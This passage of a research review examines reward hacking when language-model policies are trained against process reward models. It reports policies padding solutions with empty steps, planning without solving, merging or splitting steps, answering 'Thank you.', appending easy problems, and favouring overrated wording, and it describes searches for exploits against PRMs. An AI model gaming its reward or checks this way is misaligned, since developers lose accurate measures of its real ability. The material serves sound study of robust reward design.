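The last step gets no PRM reward because the reward for the final answer already covers it. When the Delta rewards are added up from step k, the intermediate scores cancel and leave only rₖ, so later steps can't add to an earlier step's return. (The progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues also use differences, but subtract the value before a step instead of the score after it.)

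The table applies these rules to the example, with γ = 1 and η = 0.7. It leaves out the reward for the final answer, which the padding doesn't change.

| Rule | Five useful steps | With twenty empty steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Clip | 0 | −8.0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Clip, then Delta | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.3 |

None of the four alternatives to the sum rewards the padding. Clip alone penalises it heavily, but the useful steps also get a return of −8.0 because their returns include the rewards of all later steps. With Clip followed by Delta, the useful steps get 0 and every empty step except the last gets −0.4, so only the padding is penalised.

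Delta alone has a small flaw. It drops the last step's score, so the fifth step of the five-step solution gets no reward from the PRM. If the policy adds one empty step, the fifth step's return rises to 0.9, although the solution's total stays the same. Clipping the scores before applying Delta removes this incentive to add a step, because a sound step then scores 0 in any position.

Clip does not penalise padding that the PRM rates highly, such as "Understand pattern". It can also favour merging steps. Ten steps that each score 0.65 lose 0.05 each, or 0.5 in total, but if the policy writes the same text as one step and gets the same score, it loses only 0.05.

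Gao, Xu and colleagues compared these rules with common remedies for long outputs by padding a correct solution with nonsense steps such as "Step done", repeats of a middle step, or repeats of the final sentence. With a penalty for each step, nonsense steps and repeated middle steps still raised the return. Dividing the rewards by the number of steps turns their sum into a mean, which high-scoring extra steps can raise, so this remedy failed when the final sentence was repeated often enough. In the example, twenty copies of a sentence scored at 0.95 would raise the mean from 0.90 to 0.94.

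The new rules also stabilised real training. The table shows accuracy on MATH, first when the policy always chooses its most likely next word and then when it samples.

| Reward | Most likely word | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Right answers only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Plus summed PRM scores, after one epoch | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Plus PRM scores with Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Plus PRM scores with Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
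| Plus PRM scores with Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Adding the raw PRM scores made the policy worse than it was before training. Clip and Delta prevented this harm, but the PRM still helped little. Across six Qwen models, adding the PRM scores with Clip and Delta to the reward for right answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points when the policy always output the most likely word, and raised it by 0.4 to 1.8 points when the policy sampled its words. The gain with sampling is probably real, since it appeared for all six models.

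### The minimum as the return

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, start from a mismatch. Developers who choose among finished solutions often rank them by their lowest step score, but in reinforcement learning they add the scores up. The proposed method, PURE, uses the minimum for training too. If w is the position of the worst step in a solution with n steps, the return is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for t ≤ w, and Gₜ = 0 for t > w

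Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get a return of zero. The PRM in this work gives faulty steps negative scores, so a return of zero is better than a faulty step's.

In an earlier post about the project, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that they didn't use the product of the step scores because it shrinks in long solutions and can't handle negative scores. Two faulty steps scored −0.5 each would multiply to +0.25.

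The implementation changes the scores and leaves the rest of the training code alone:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The fraction is a weight, and lower scores get larger weights. As the temperature T approaches 0, the worst step's weight approaches 1 and the others approach 0, so the sum of the new scores approaches the lowest score. For the four-step pen solution, whose lowest score was 0.20, the new scores add up to 0.20 with T = 0.1, the setting used in training. With T = 1, they add up to 0.62, which is closer to the mean.

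Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a solution from training that rotates a complex number about a point. The first three of its nine steps are planning, and the other six carry out the plan, with mistakes. They use T = 1, and the last column below applies their formula with T = 0.1.

| Step | PRM score | Return, sum | Return, minimum (T = 1) | Return, minimum (T = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
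| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Training on the sum of the step rewards makes the three planning steps more likely and all later steps less likely, so the policy learns to plan without solving the problem. Training on the minimum makes every step less likely, as would a reward based on the final answer, which is wrong here.

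The largest penalty falls on the first wrong step, as Cheng and colleagues point out, but only at the higher temperature. At T = 0.1, the four sound steps at the start get the same penalty as the first error. The policy can still learn that those steps are good from other solutions where they lead to better endings, but within this solution the rule discards most of the detail that step scores are supposed to provide.

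### When training collapses

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. They compared three rewards: PRM scores alone, verified final answers alone, and a mixture that used PRM scores for every problem and verified answers for a random tenth (about 800).

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the sum led to collapse at about step 25, both with PRM scores alone and with the mixture. By step 80, the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to around 30%. Training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

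However, the minimum didn't prevent reward hacking when the policy learned only from the PRM. At step 270, the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The same thing happened in every run that used only PRM scores.

The team's *Logs of PURE* (2025) reports that training with the sum was also stable when the policy had verified answers for all 8,000 problems. The resulting model averaged 51.2%, compared with 50.9% for the model trained with the minimum and the same answers. The choice of rule therefore mattered a great deal only when verified answers were scarce.

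Gao, Xu and colleagues also had the correct answer to every problem, but their policy still collapsed when it was rewarded with the sum of its step scores. A likely reason is that their PRM gave positive scores even to nonsense, so every extra step increased the total reward. The PRM in PURE gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong, so at least some padding lowers the total. The two projects also used different policies and training algorithms, so this comparison can't settle the question.

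### Planning, one long step, and "Thank you"

Cheng and colleagues describe three forms of hacking. In the first, the policy plans but doesn't solve, as we would expect from the rotation example. Asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, one policy wrote seven steps with headings. The steps recommend rewriting the terms with identities, looking for relationships between the angles, and adding the results "to arrive at the final numerical value", but the response never gives a number. Using the minimum of the step rewards instead of their sum removed this behaviour.

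In the second form, the policy puts its whole solution into a single step. This happened because of the baseline, the expected reward that training subtracts to decide whether a solution did better than usual. Cheng and colleagues had first tried subtracting, from each step's reward, the average reward per step in the other solutions to the same problem. If that average is 0.1 and two solutions each have a total process reward of 0.5, one with four steps ends up with 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, while one with a single step ends up with 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

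The PRM split solutions into steps at blank lines, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. When asked for the median to the base of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32, for example, it wrote a page of working as one step and got √545 instead of 30. Calculating the baseline per token (a word or part of a word) and dividing it by a fixed maximum length, instead of the length of the response, removed the incentive to merge steps.

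In the third form, the policy doesn't attempt the problem. It writes "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. The PRM gives these responses high scores, presumably because they contain no mathematical error. Taking the minimum step score makes this worse, since a policy that writes no difficult steps can't get a low score for one. This form was the most common when PRM scores were the only reward, and the policy eventually ended up in it.

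Cheng and colleagues consider this last form inevitable with current discriminative PRMs. Such a PRM processes text from left to right, so its score for "Thank you." can't reflect whether more text follows. But a developer could mark the end of the response in the text and train the PRM to give a low score to any response that ends without an answer. The developer could also use a rule to reject responses without a final answer before the PRM scores them. The failure therefore seems to come more from how developers train and use these PRMs than from their left-to-right processing.

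### Adding answers for a tenth of the problems

PURE's solution is to mix in some verified answers. When 800 of the 8,000 problems had these answers, training with the minimum remained stable for all 500 steps. The table shows the average accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Answers only | PRM only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
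| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

The mixture did best for all three models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly all of the gain over answers alone comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The model solved 33 of them with the mixture and 24 with answers alone, a difference of 22.5 percentage points. Averaged over the five benchmarks, that difference accounts for 4.5 points of the 5.0-point gain.

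The *Logs of PURE* also include runs with other numbers of answers. Separating AMC23 from the other four benchmarks shows how much the averages depend on it:

| Reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AMC23 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| PRM only | 60.0 | 45.4 |
| PRM and 80 answers | 65.0 | 44.1 |
| PRM and 800 answers | 82.5 | 46.0 |
| PRM and 8,000 answers | 72.5 | 45.6 |

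The 82.5 is probably largely luck, because it's hard to see why 800 answers should help so much more than 8,000 on one benchmark and make almost no difference on the rest. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing, because the mixture beat answers alone by 4 to 5 points on four of the five benchmarks and tied on the fifth.

All of these scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run. Cheng and colleagues saved the model every 50 training steps, so a 500-step run gave them ten to choose from. This favours every method to some extent, but it matters most for training with PRM scores alone, where the best checkpoint comes before the collapse and so the score doesn't reflect it. A developer with no verified answers couldn't easily tell when to stop, because the PRM's reward keeps rising after the policy has started to hack it.

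Training with the PRM also reportedly needs only about 30% as many training steps as training with answers alone to reach the same accuracy on 500 MATH problems. This may well be true, but the figure doesn't include the computing time the PRM needs to score every solution.

The comparison used to choose T = 0.1 probably contains an error. For Qwen2.5-7B trained with the mixture, the reported averages are 42.8% at T = 0.01, 45.6% at T = 0.1 and 42.8% at T = 1. But the five benchmark scores behind the 45.6% average are identical to those reported elsewhere for the same model trained with PRM scores alone, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

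It also isn't clear that 800 answers would prevent reward hacking indefinitely. A right answer earns 1 point, but only on a tenth of the problems, so a policy that is always right earns an average of just 0.1 more per problem from the answer check than one that is always wrong. If the PRM scores "Thank you." 0.2 higher than a real solution, "Thank you." still earns more reward overall. The answers may have worked by keeping the policy from drifting towards such responses in the first place.

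One of the mixed runs did collapse. In that run, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the weight of the PRM scores doubled. Training went well until step 361, when the model began to write long, highly repetitive responses that passed the answer check because their final answers were correct. By step 365, reward and accuracy had dropped sharply.

They tried using a program to detect repeated text and giving such responses no credit for the right answer. This didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words. The PRM didn't give this repetition low scores either, which they attribute to the lack of such repetition in its training data. Using the minimum step score can't solve the problem, because repeating a sound step doesn't change the lowest score.

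### Generative PRMs and new exploits

Cheng and colleagues suggest that generative PRMs might recognise empty and repetitive responses. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with generative PRMs and found that it exploited them in other ways. Their main PRM has 14 billion parameters. It judges each step, then gives an overall verdict on whether the final answer is right. They trained it on another model's judgements, without verified answers.

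The policy first received only the PRM's overall verdict as its reward. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum while accuracy on MATH and AIME problems fell to almost zero. The policy had learned to append an easy problem and solve it. In one case, it had to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. It answered 2.5 instead of 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −½ without being asked. The PRM judged the appended problem and gave full marks.

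Rahman and colleagues stopped this by rewarding a response only if it had one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. With the overall verdict as its reward, the policy then averaged 47.4% over six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on verified answers.

This reward doesn't use the step verdicts directly, so the policy gains nothing from changing the number of steps unless that affects the overall verdict. When Rahman and colleagues added the step verdicts to the reward, the policy began to manipulate the number of steps. One version was

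reward = 0.4 × (k/n) + 0.6 × y

where k of the n steps are correct and y is 1 if the overall verdict is favourable. The policy learned to split simple operations into many small ones. At training step 80, it took 19 steps to find all the number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. At training step 270, it took 39 steps to reach the same answer. The later solution spends three steps on noting that the problem uses number bases, and three more on rewriting 17 in base b as b + 7.

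The direct gain from splitting steps is tiny. Suppose one step in each of these solutions is wrong and the overall verdict is favourable. Splitting then raises the fraction of correct steps from 18/19 to 38/39, and the reward from 0.979 to 0.990. But Rahman and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that compares 16 solutions to the same problem by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If all 16 get a favourable verdict and half have each reward, the training signals are −1 and +1. A reward difference of about 0.01 therefore influences training as much as the difference between right and wrong answers would in an evenly divided group.

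A second version, selective advantage, is meant to avoid punishing good steps in bad solutions. If a solution does better than average, only its correct steps get credit, and if it does worse, only its incorrect steps get a penalty. The number of steps kept growing with this version too. Rahman and colleagues explain that the PRM struggled with very long solutions and found few errors in them. The rule may also have contributed, because a step that the PRM marks as correct can gain but never lose, so adding trivial steps carries little risk.

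A third version gives each correct step in an n-step solution 1/n and each wrong one −1/n. It led to the opposite behaviour, with the policy putting its entire solution into one step. Rahman and colleagues attribute this collapse to a single correct step earning 1 while each of several correct steps earns only a fraction, though those fractions still add up to 1. The remaining bias comes from the next operation, which subtracts the average step reward from every step, as in the first baseline Cheng and colleagues tried.

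If a solution with four correct steps receives a reward of 0.25 per step and a solution with one correct step receives 1, the five rewards have an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Subtracting the average from each reward, dividing by the standard deviation and adding up the results within each solution gives −2 for the first and +2 for the second, although both are flawless.

Selective advantage did best among the versions that used step verdicts, averaging 44.0% over MATH and two years of AIME, compared with 41.1% for the overall verdict alone. The 44.0% presumably comes from a version that penalised extra steps, since the number of steps kept growing when selective advantage had no such penalty. The reward that used the fraction of correct steps did worst. Step verdicts can apparently help a little, but only after the developer has stopped the policy from gaining reward by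 changing the number of steps.

### What a credit rule can and can't fix

The sum, the minimum, Clip and Delta all compute the reward from a list of scores, so two solutions with the same list get the same reward, whatever they contain. A better rule can remove incentives that come from the number of steps. Clip and Delta stop a policy from gaining more reward with each extra step, and a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps removes the gain from merging them. But if "Thank you." and a correct one-line solution both score 0.95, any such rule gives them the same reward. The developer then has to change the PRM or add a separate check, such as verifying the answer or requiring a particular format.

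*Cliff* (2026) states this limit more formally for a method that can give a wrong solution some credit for the part before its first mistake. Each token in that part earns λA − b, where A is the credit for a token in a correct solution, λ is the fraction of it that a wrong solution keeps, and b is a baseline. A policy can't gain by lengthening the sound part of a wrong solution if

λ ≤ b/A

With the paper's estimate of b = 0.05 and an assumed A of 0.5, λ could be at most 0.1. The main experiments set λ to 0, which removes the incentive to pad but also gives no credit for getting further before going wrong. *Cliff* argues that a larger λ is acceptable when the extra text is real reasoning, and that only the judge's verdict on the text can distinguish reasoning from padding.

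## How do policies earn high scores for wrong reasoning?

If a PRM gives a wrong step a high score, no rule for combining step scores can correct the error. Such steps may be rare in the solutions developers use to test the PRM, but training can make them common because a policy learns to write more of whatever earns the most reward.

Suppose a policy writes three kinds of solution. Correct solutions score 0.90, ordinary wrong ones score 0.30, and wrong ones with an error that the PRM overlooks score 0.95. Each training update multiplies the probability of every solution by exp(score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Real training is noisier but pushes in the same direction. The table shows how the share of each kind changes on an easier and a harder set of problems. Initially, 20% of solutions are correct on the easier set and only 0.1% on the harder one, while 1% contain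 an overlooked error on both.

| Updates | Easier set: right | Easier set: overrated | Harder set: right | Harder set: overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 92% | 8% | 5% | 83% |
| 50 | 62% | 38% | 1% | 99% |
| 100 | 12% | 88% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Before training, the PRM overrates one solution in a hundred on both sets, so it would look accurate in a test on random samples. On the easier set, training helps a lot at first because correct solutions score much higher than ordinary incorrect ones. The overrated solutions take over later because they score slightly higher than the correct ones. On the harder set, there are hardly any correct solutions to reinforce, so the overrated ones dominate after ten updates.

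Being rare at first does little to stop overrated solutions from spreading. If they had started out 100 times rarer, they would have needed only about seven more updates to become as common as the ordinary wrong solutions. However, the policy has to produce such a solution at least once before training can reinforce it.

A policy can only learn to exploit a PRM's scoring errors if they depend on what the policy writes. Random errors would not favour one way of writing over another. But a PRM normally gives the same text the same score, so a policy can learn to repeat reasoning that the PRM scored too highly.

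Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using answer checkers instead of PRMs. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with an otherwise perfect checker that accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start and went on doing the arithmetic. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code and made up the output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, gives final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the unaltered checker.

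The outcome depends on how common the rewarded habit, or trigger, is and how it relates to right answers. Egashira and colleagues average the true advantage (how much better than usual the perfect checker rates a response) over the responses that contain the trigger. Common triggers with a negative average led to collapse. Rare triggers with a negative average usually faded, while rare ones with a positive average could spread along with the correct reasoning they accompanied.

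The fading may not happen with PRMs, because a yes-or-no checker gives a trick no more reward than a right answer, whereas a PRM can score a wrong solution above a right one. Even equal scores are safe only when the policy is already fairly good. If the overrated solutions in the example scored 0.90, the same as right ones, they would settle at about 5% of solutions on the easier set but 91% on the harder one.

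### Training on AIME problems with two PRMs

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained two policies on problems from the 2024 AIME with PRM scores as the only reward. Both runs used GRPO and started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. One used Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which predicts the chance of success, so the reward was its score for the last step. The other used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first error, so the reward was the lowest step score.

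With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The paper's abstract describes policies with rewards above 0.9 and accuracy below 4%, but only the Qwen run passed 0.9.

In that run, the policy ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This contains no reasoning, and neither do the "Thank you." responses that Cheng and colleagues saw, so only the Skywork run shows wrong reasoning earning high scores. Tiwari and colleagues describe the Skywork run's solutions as elaborate but flawed.

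Tiwari and colleagues don't give the policy's accuracy before training, but it was probably close to zero, like that of the small Llama model in Park and colleagues' tests. The Skywork run therefore shows that the reward can rise a long way with almost no gain in accuracy on problems where the policy had few right solutions to reinforce, much like the harder set in the example. It doesn't show that training on PRM scores destroyed an ability the policy had. A run rewarded for right answers would have shown whether this policy could learn from these problems at all, but Tiwari and colleagues don't report one.

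The closest independent evidence is *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), which used the same 1.5B policy and a 7B one on easier problems, from MATH and GSM8K. When the step scores were combined into one reward that replaced answer checking, the PRM's scores rose while the share of right answers stayed flat. Gupta and Joshi report that in this study the 1.5B policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. This is stronger evidence of harm than the AIME runs, because the policy's accuracy started much higher and had more room to fall. No one seems to have published a direct replication of the AIME runs.

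Agrawal and colleagues also found that PRM scores matched correctness fairly well on 500 MATH problems but much less well on two harder sets, where many correct solutions got low scores. When correct solutions are underrated, a wrong solution needs less overrating to outscore them.

### How much of the reward came from style

To find out how much of the Skywork run's gain came from wording, Tiwari and colleagues took the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, which it hadn't trained on, and rephrased them without changing the mathematics. They compared three average scores:

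| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the part that rephrasing removed to style and the rest to content.

Wording accounted for 43% of the gain in score, but the undeserved share was probably larger. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so much of the content that earned the other 57% was probably wrong too. The 43% figure comes from a single run with the smallest PRM in the study.

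Rephrasing may lower scores slightly regardless of what the policy has learned. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, it lowered the scores that the larger Skywork PRM gave by 0.02 on average. If it had the same effect here, style would account for about 38% of the gain. Rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions as well would have shown how large this correction should be.

That separate test used PRM-BiasBench, a set of ProcessBench solutions that Tiwari and colleagues edited with GPT-4o. Four kinds of edit preserve the meaning, and the other four should lower the score. The table shows the average change in score for the two 7B PRMs.

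| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the wording longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the wording shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within steps | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

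Changes of style moved the great majority of scores by less than 0.1. Yet rephrasing cost the trained policy's solutions 0.17 on average. This is what we would expect if training had selected the few kinds of wording that the PRM overrates. Part of the difference may come from the size of the PRM, however, because the policy trained against the 1.5B version. (Tiwari and colleagues also used gradients to search for strings of text that raise the scores of flawed solutions, and this 1.5B PRM was much easier to fool than either 7B one.)

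The results for corrupted logic are less consistent, both between the PRMs and within the paper. According to the text, the Skywork PRM reliably penalises an unrelated question and the Qwen PRM largely does not, but the averages above fall more for the Qwen PRM.

The Skywork PRM's small response to false assumptions may also be less of a failure than it looks. In one example, the edit adds the assumption that a and b are both greater than 20 to a solution about remainders. If the solution never uses that assumption, its answer can still be right, so a PRM that predicts success should not lower its score much.

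Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) report much greater sensitivity to edits that leave the answer unchanged in *EST-PRM*. When they reordered whole steps without breaking the dependencies between them, the *Math-Shepherd* PRM's score rose by more than 10% for about a third of solutions. The correlation between its scores and correctness fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

These results don't directly contradict Tiwari and colleagues' finding. They include other PRMs and heavier edits, and inflation is measured as a relative change, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts even though the absolute rise is only 0.02. Human checkers also found that reordering had damaged the reasoning in 11.3% of a sample. Shihab and colleagues removed the flagged cases but may have missed similar ones outside the sample.

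### Are PRMs only fluency detectors?

The Qwen PRM must compare a solution's steps with the question, because its score fell by 0.85 on average when Tiwari and colleagues edited questions so that they no longer matched the solutions. In one edit, Jeff's work is 8 miles away instead of 3, but the solution still begins with a 3-mile walk. A fluency detector would give this solution the same score as before, since it is exactly as fluent. For the Qwen PRM, these results make it hard to accept Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that current PRMs "function as fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers".

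The strongest PRMs also find most first errors on ProcessBench, where wrong steps usually read as smoothly as right ones, so they can't be scoring fluency alone. The claim that PRMs score only fluency fits the small Skywork PRM better, though even there more than half of the gain remained after rephrasing. A single opening line is no more fluent than a full solution, but it gives the PRM nothing to mark wrong, so the Qwen PRM's collapse doesn't support the claim.

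A PRM can do well on ProcessBench and still be a poor reward, because the policy being trained may make different errors from those in the benchmark. Suppose a PRM catches 90% of ordinary errors but only 5% of a particular kind. If that kind makes up 2% of the errors in a test set, the PRM catches 88% of them overall. After training, the policy may have largely stopped making the errors that the PRM catches, so that the kind it mostly misses makes up 95% of those that remain. The same PRM then catches only 9% of the policy's errors.

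Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, give a real example in which the problems stay the same. For each of 54 GSM8K problems, they gave Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B a correct solution and three corrupted versions of it. The PRM scored the correct solution highest every time. But when they searched for edits that would fool the PRM, they found a wrong version that outscored the correct solution for 8 of the 54 problems. The PRM was therefore reliable on the prepared corruptions but not on the wrong solutions found by searching.

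These results don't show how well a PRM detects errors in the solutions of a policy that has trained against it. Human experts could mark the first error in solutions sampled throughout training, as they did for ProcessBench, and compare their labels with the PRM's scores. Tiwari and colleagues tracked only the final answers, which can't show which wrong steps the PRM accepted.

### Searching for failures in advance

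Shihab and Afrin's stress tests, from August 2026, search for many different failures of a fixed PRM. The search starts from correct solutions and counts an edit as an exploit if it makes the answer wrong and raises the PRM's score. It uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides candidates into cells and keeps the best one in each, so that one successful trick doesn't crowd out the rest. The cells form a grid of five kinds of edit (such as confident conclusions, formal language and added checks) at five strengths.

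Shihab and Afrin tried 45 edits on each of 107 GSM8K solutions. When solutions were scored by the mean step score from the 7B Qwen PRM, 44 edits were exploits, spread over 10 of the 25 cells, and the most effective one raised the score by 0.294. Most combined a wrong answer with smooth but empty checking steps that scored above the solution's average. Shihab and Afrin attributed the rise to this padding, because edits that corrupted the solution without padding it never raised the score.

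Exploits worked on 17% of the problems, but raised the score by more than 0.1 on only 4%. The number of exploits can therefore be misleading. A PRM from the RLHFlow project had 645, but none raised its score by more than 0.005.

Scoring each solution by its lowest step score left one exploit for the Qwen PRM on GSM8K. Adding text can't raise the lowest score, but rewriting the lowest-scoring step can. On MATH, this method still allowed 19 exploits, compared with 41 when step scores were averaged, but the largest gain fell from 0.232 to 0.020.

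In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) found that the choice of rule also matters when a solution omits a necessary step. Zheng deleted such a step from one of 32 candidate solutions to each problem and rescored that solution. Across seven PRMs and two problem sets, the deletion changed which solution was chosen more often when solutions were ranked by the product than by the geometric mean, which corrects for length. The average difference was about 10 percentage points, but only one or two for the Qwen PRM. Zheng notes that a different choice isn't always worse, because its final answer may still be right.

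The main contribution of Shihab and Afrin's paper is an account of what such a search can certify. If it finds an exploit, the PRM has that weakness. If it finds nothing in a cell, the cell may still contain an exploit that the search missed. Suppose a developer has somehow guaranteed that no exploit in a fraction ρ of the cells can raise the score by more than ε, and that the largest possible rise in the remaining cells is U. Then the average, over all cells, of the largest rise in each is at most

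ρε + (1 − ρ)U

With 24 of the 25 cells repaired, ε = 0.02 and U = 0.294, the average is at most 0.031. But the worst exploit can still raise the score by 0.294, which matters most if training selects whatever scores highest. Repairing more cells doesn't guarantee a smaller worst case until the developer repairs the cell with the worst exploit. Shihab and Afrin show this on an artificial grid of 576 cells where they know every weakness. With 96% of the cells repaired, the worst remaining exploit was still 62% as severe as the original worst one.

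A guarantee about the worst case needs a measure of how different two attacks are. If no tested attack raises the score by more than ε, every possible attack lies within distance d of a tested one, and the rise in score changes by at most L per unit of distance, then no attack can raise the score by more than

ε + Ld

Shihab and Afrin illustrate the bound for the Qwen PRM with ε = 0.02, L = 0.46 and d = 1, which gives 0.48. That is higher than the largest rise they found, so it offers little reassurance. If they count all 25 cells as tested, d becomes 0 and the bound falls to 0.02, but this treats all the attacks in a cell as identical. The value of L is also only the largest rate of change they observed, so they present both figures as illustrations rather than guarantees.

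MAP-Elites had no clear advantage over simpler methods at this scale. Trying every cell in turn found exploits in 12 cells, compared with 10 for MAP-Elites with the same number of attempts.

A policy also won't necessarily discover the same exploits. It may never write some of the edits the search tried, and it can write things that fit none of the five kinds. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a scorer's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, alongside deliberate attacks, because tests on a fixed set of outputs may understate how often the policy finds errors it can exploit.

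## Can the scorer be kept accurate while the policy improves?

A PRM trained on an old policy's solutions can be trained further on the current policy's, but step labels from people or from a completer are too expensive to collect after every update. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) introduces PRIME, which avoids this expense by updating the PRM on every batch of solutions using only a check of their final answers.

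### How PRIME gets token rewards from final answers

PRIME's PRM is a language model that starts as a copy of the policy. Another copy, the reference model, stays frozen. The reward for a token compares the probabilities that the two models give it:

r(token) = β ln [ p(token under the PRM) / p(token under the reference model) ]

With β = 0.05, as in the experiments, a token's reward is 0.035 if the PRM assigns it twice the probability that the reference model does, and −0.035 if the PRM assigns it half. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced this kind of PRM, which researchers call implicit because no part of the model outputs a score.

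Logarithms turn products into sums, so the token rewards add up to β times the log-ratio for the whole solution. Training converts this total into a probability that the answer is right, and applies a cross-entropy loss with a single label per solution. A total of 2.2 gives a probability of 90%. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, the PRM can reach this total by making each token about 4.5% more likely than the reference model does.

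The label fixes only the total, and the PRM has to learn how to divide it among the steps by seeing many solutions. Suppose most solutions to the pen problem begin with "Eight pens at £3 each come to £24", and some turn out correct while others don't. Making this sentence less likely would worsen the PRM's predictions for the correct solutions. But if nearly all solutions that take 10% of £24 to be £4.80 fail, making the sentence with that error less likely improves the predictions.

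Training repeats five steps:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks the final answers, or runs tests if the solution is code. Problems that the policy solves too often or too rarely drop out.
3. The PRM and the reference model process the remaining solutions, which gives the token rewards.
4. The PRM trains on the solutions and their outcomes.
5. The policy trains on the sum of two signals, one from the token rewards and one from the outcomes. Each signal has the average for the other three solutions subtracted.

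At the start, the PRM and the reference model are identical, so every token reward is zero.

These rewards measure a form of success rather than correctness. For any prefix,

total reward so far = β ln E[exp(r/β)]

where E is the average over the reference model's completions and r is the PRM's total for the completed solution. This is the formula of the entropy-regularised PRM, with the PRM's prediction in place of the true outcome. The reward for a token is the change in this quantity, which makes it similar to Setlur and colleagues' progress reward, with the reference model as the prover.

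Updating the PRM keeps its predictions matched to the policy's current outputs, but the score of a prefix still depends on how the initial model would continue it. Using the current policy as the reference model removes this mismatch. Cui and colleagues got similar training rewards with either reference model. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) also updates the reference model, using the previous version of the policy.

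Cui and colleagues argue that rewards of this form, known as potential-based shaping, speed up learning without changing which policy is best. But that guarantee requires every finished solution to have the same final value. In PRIME, the final value is the PRM's total for the solution, so a wrong solution that the PRM overrates earns more than other wrong solutions. A policy can exploit such mistakes unless updates to the PRM correct them.

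### Fixed and updated PRMs

To test the updates, Cui and colleagues trained a separate PRM in advance on 500,000 examples generated by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. They kept this PRM fixed in one run and updated it in another. In a third run, the PRM started as a copy of the policy and learned only from the policy's solutions.

They measured how often each PRM gave a correct solution a higher total score than an incorrect one. The fixed PRM started out accurate but gradually became less so, while both updated PRMs became more accurate. Updating the pre-trained PRM also produced a better policy than keeping it fixed. These two runs started with the same PRM and differed only in the updates, so this is good evidence that the policy had changed enough for updating the PRM to help.

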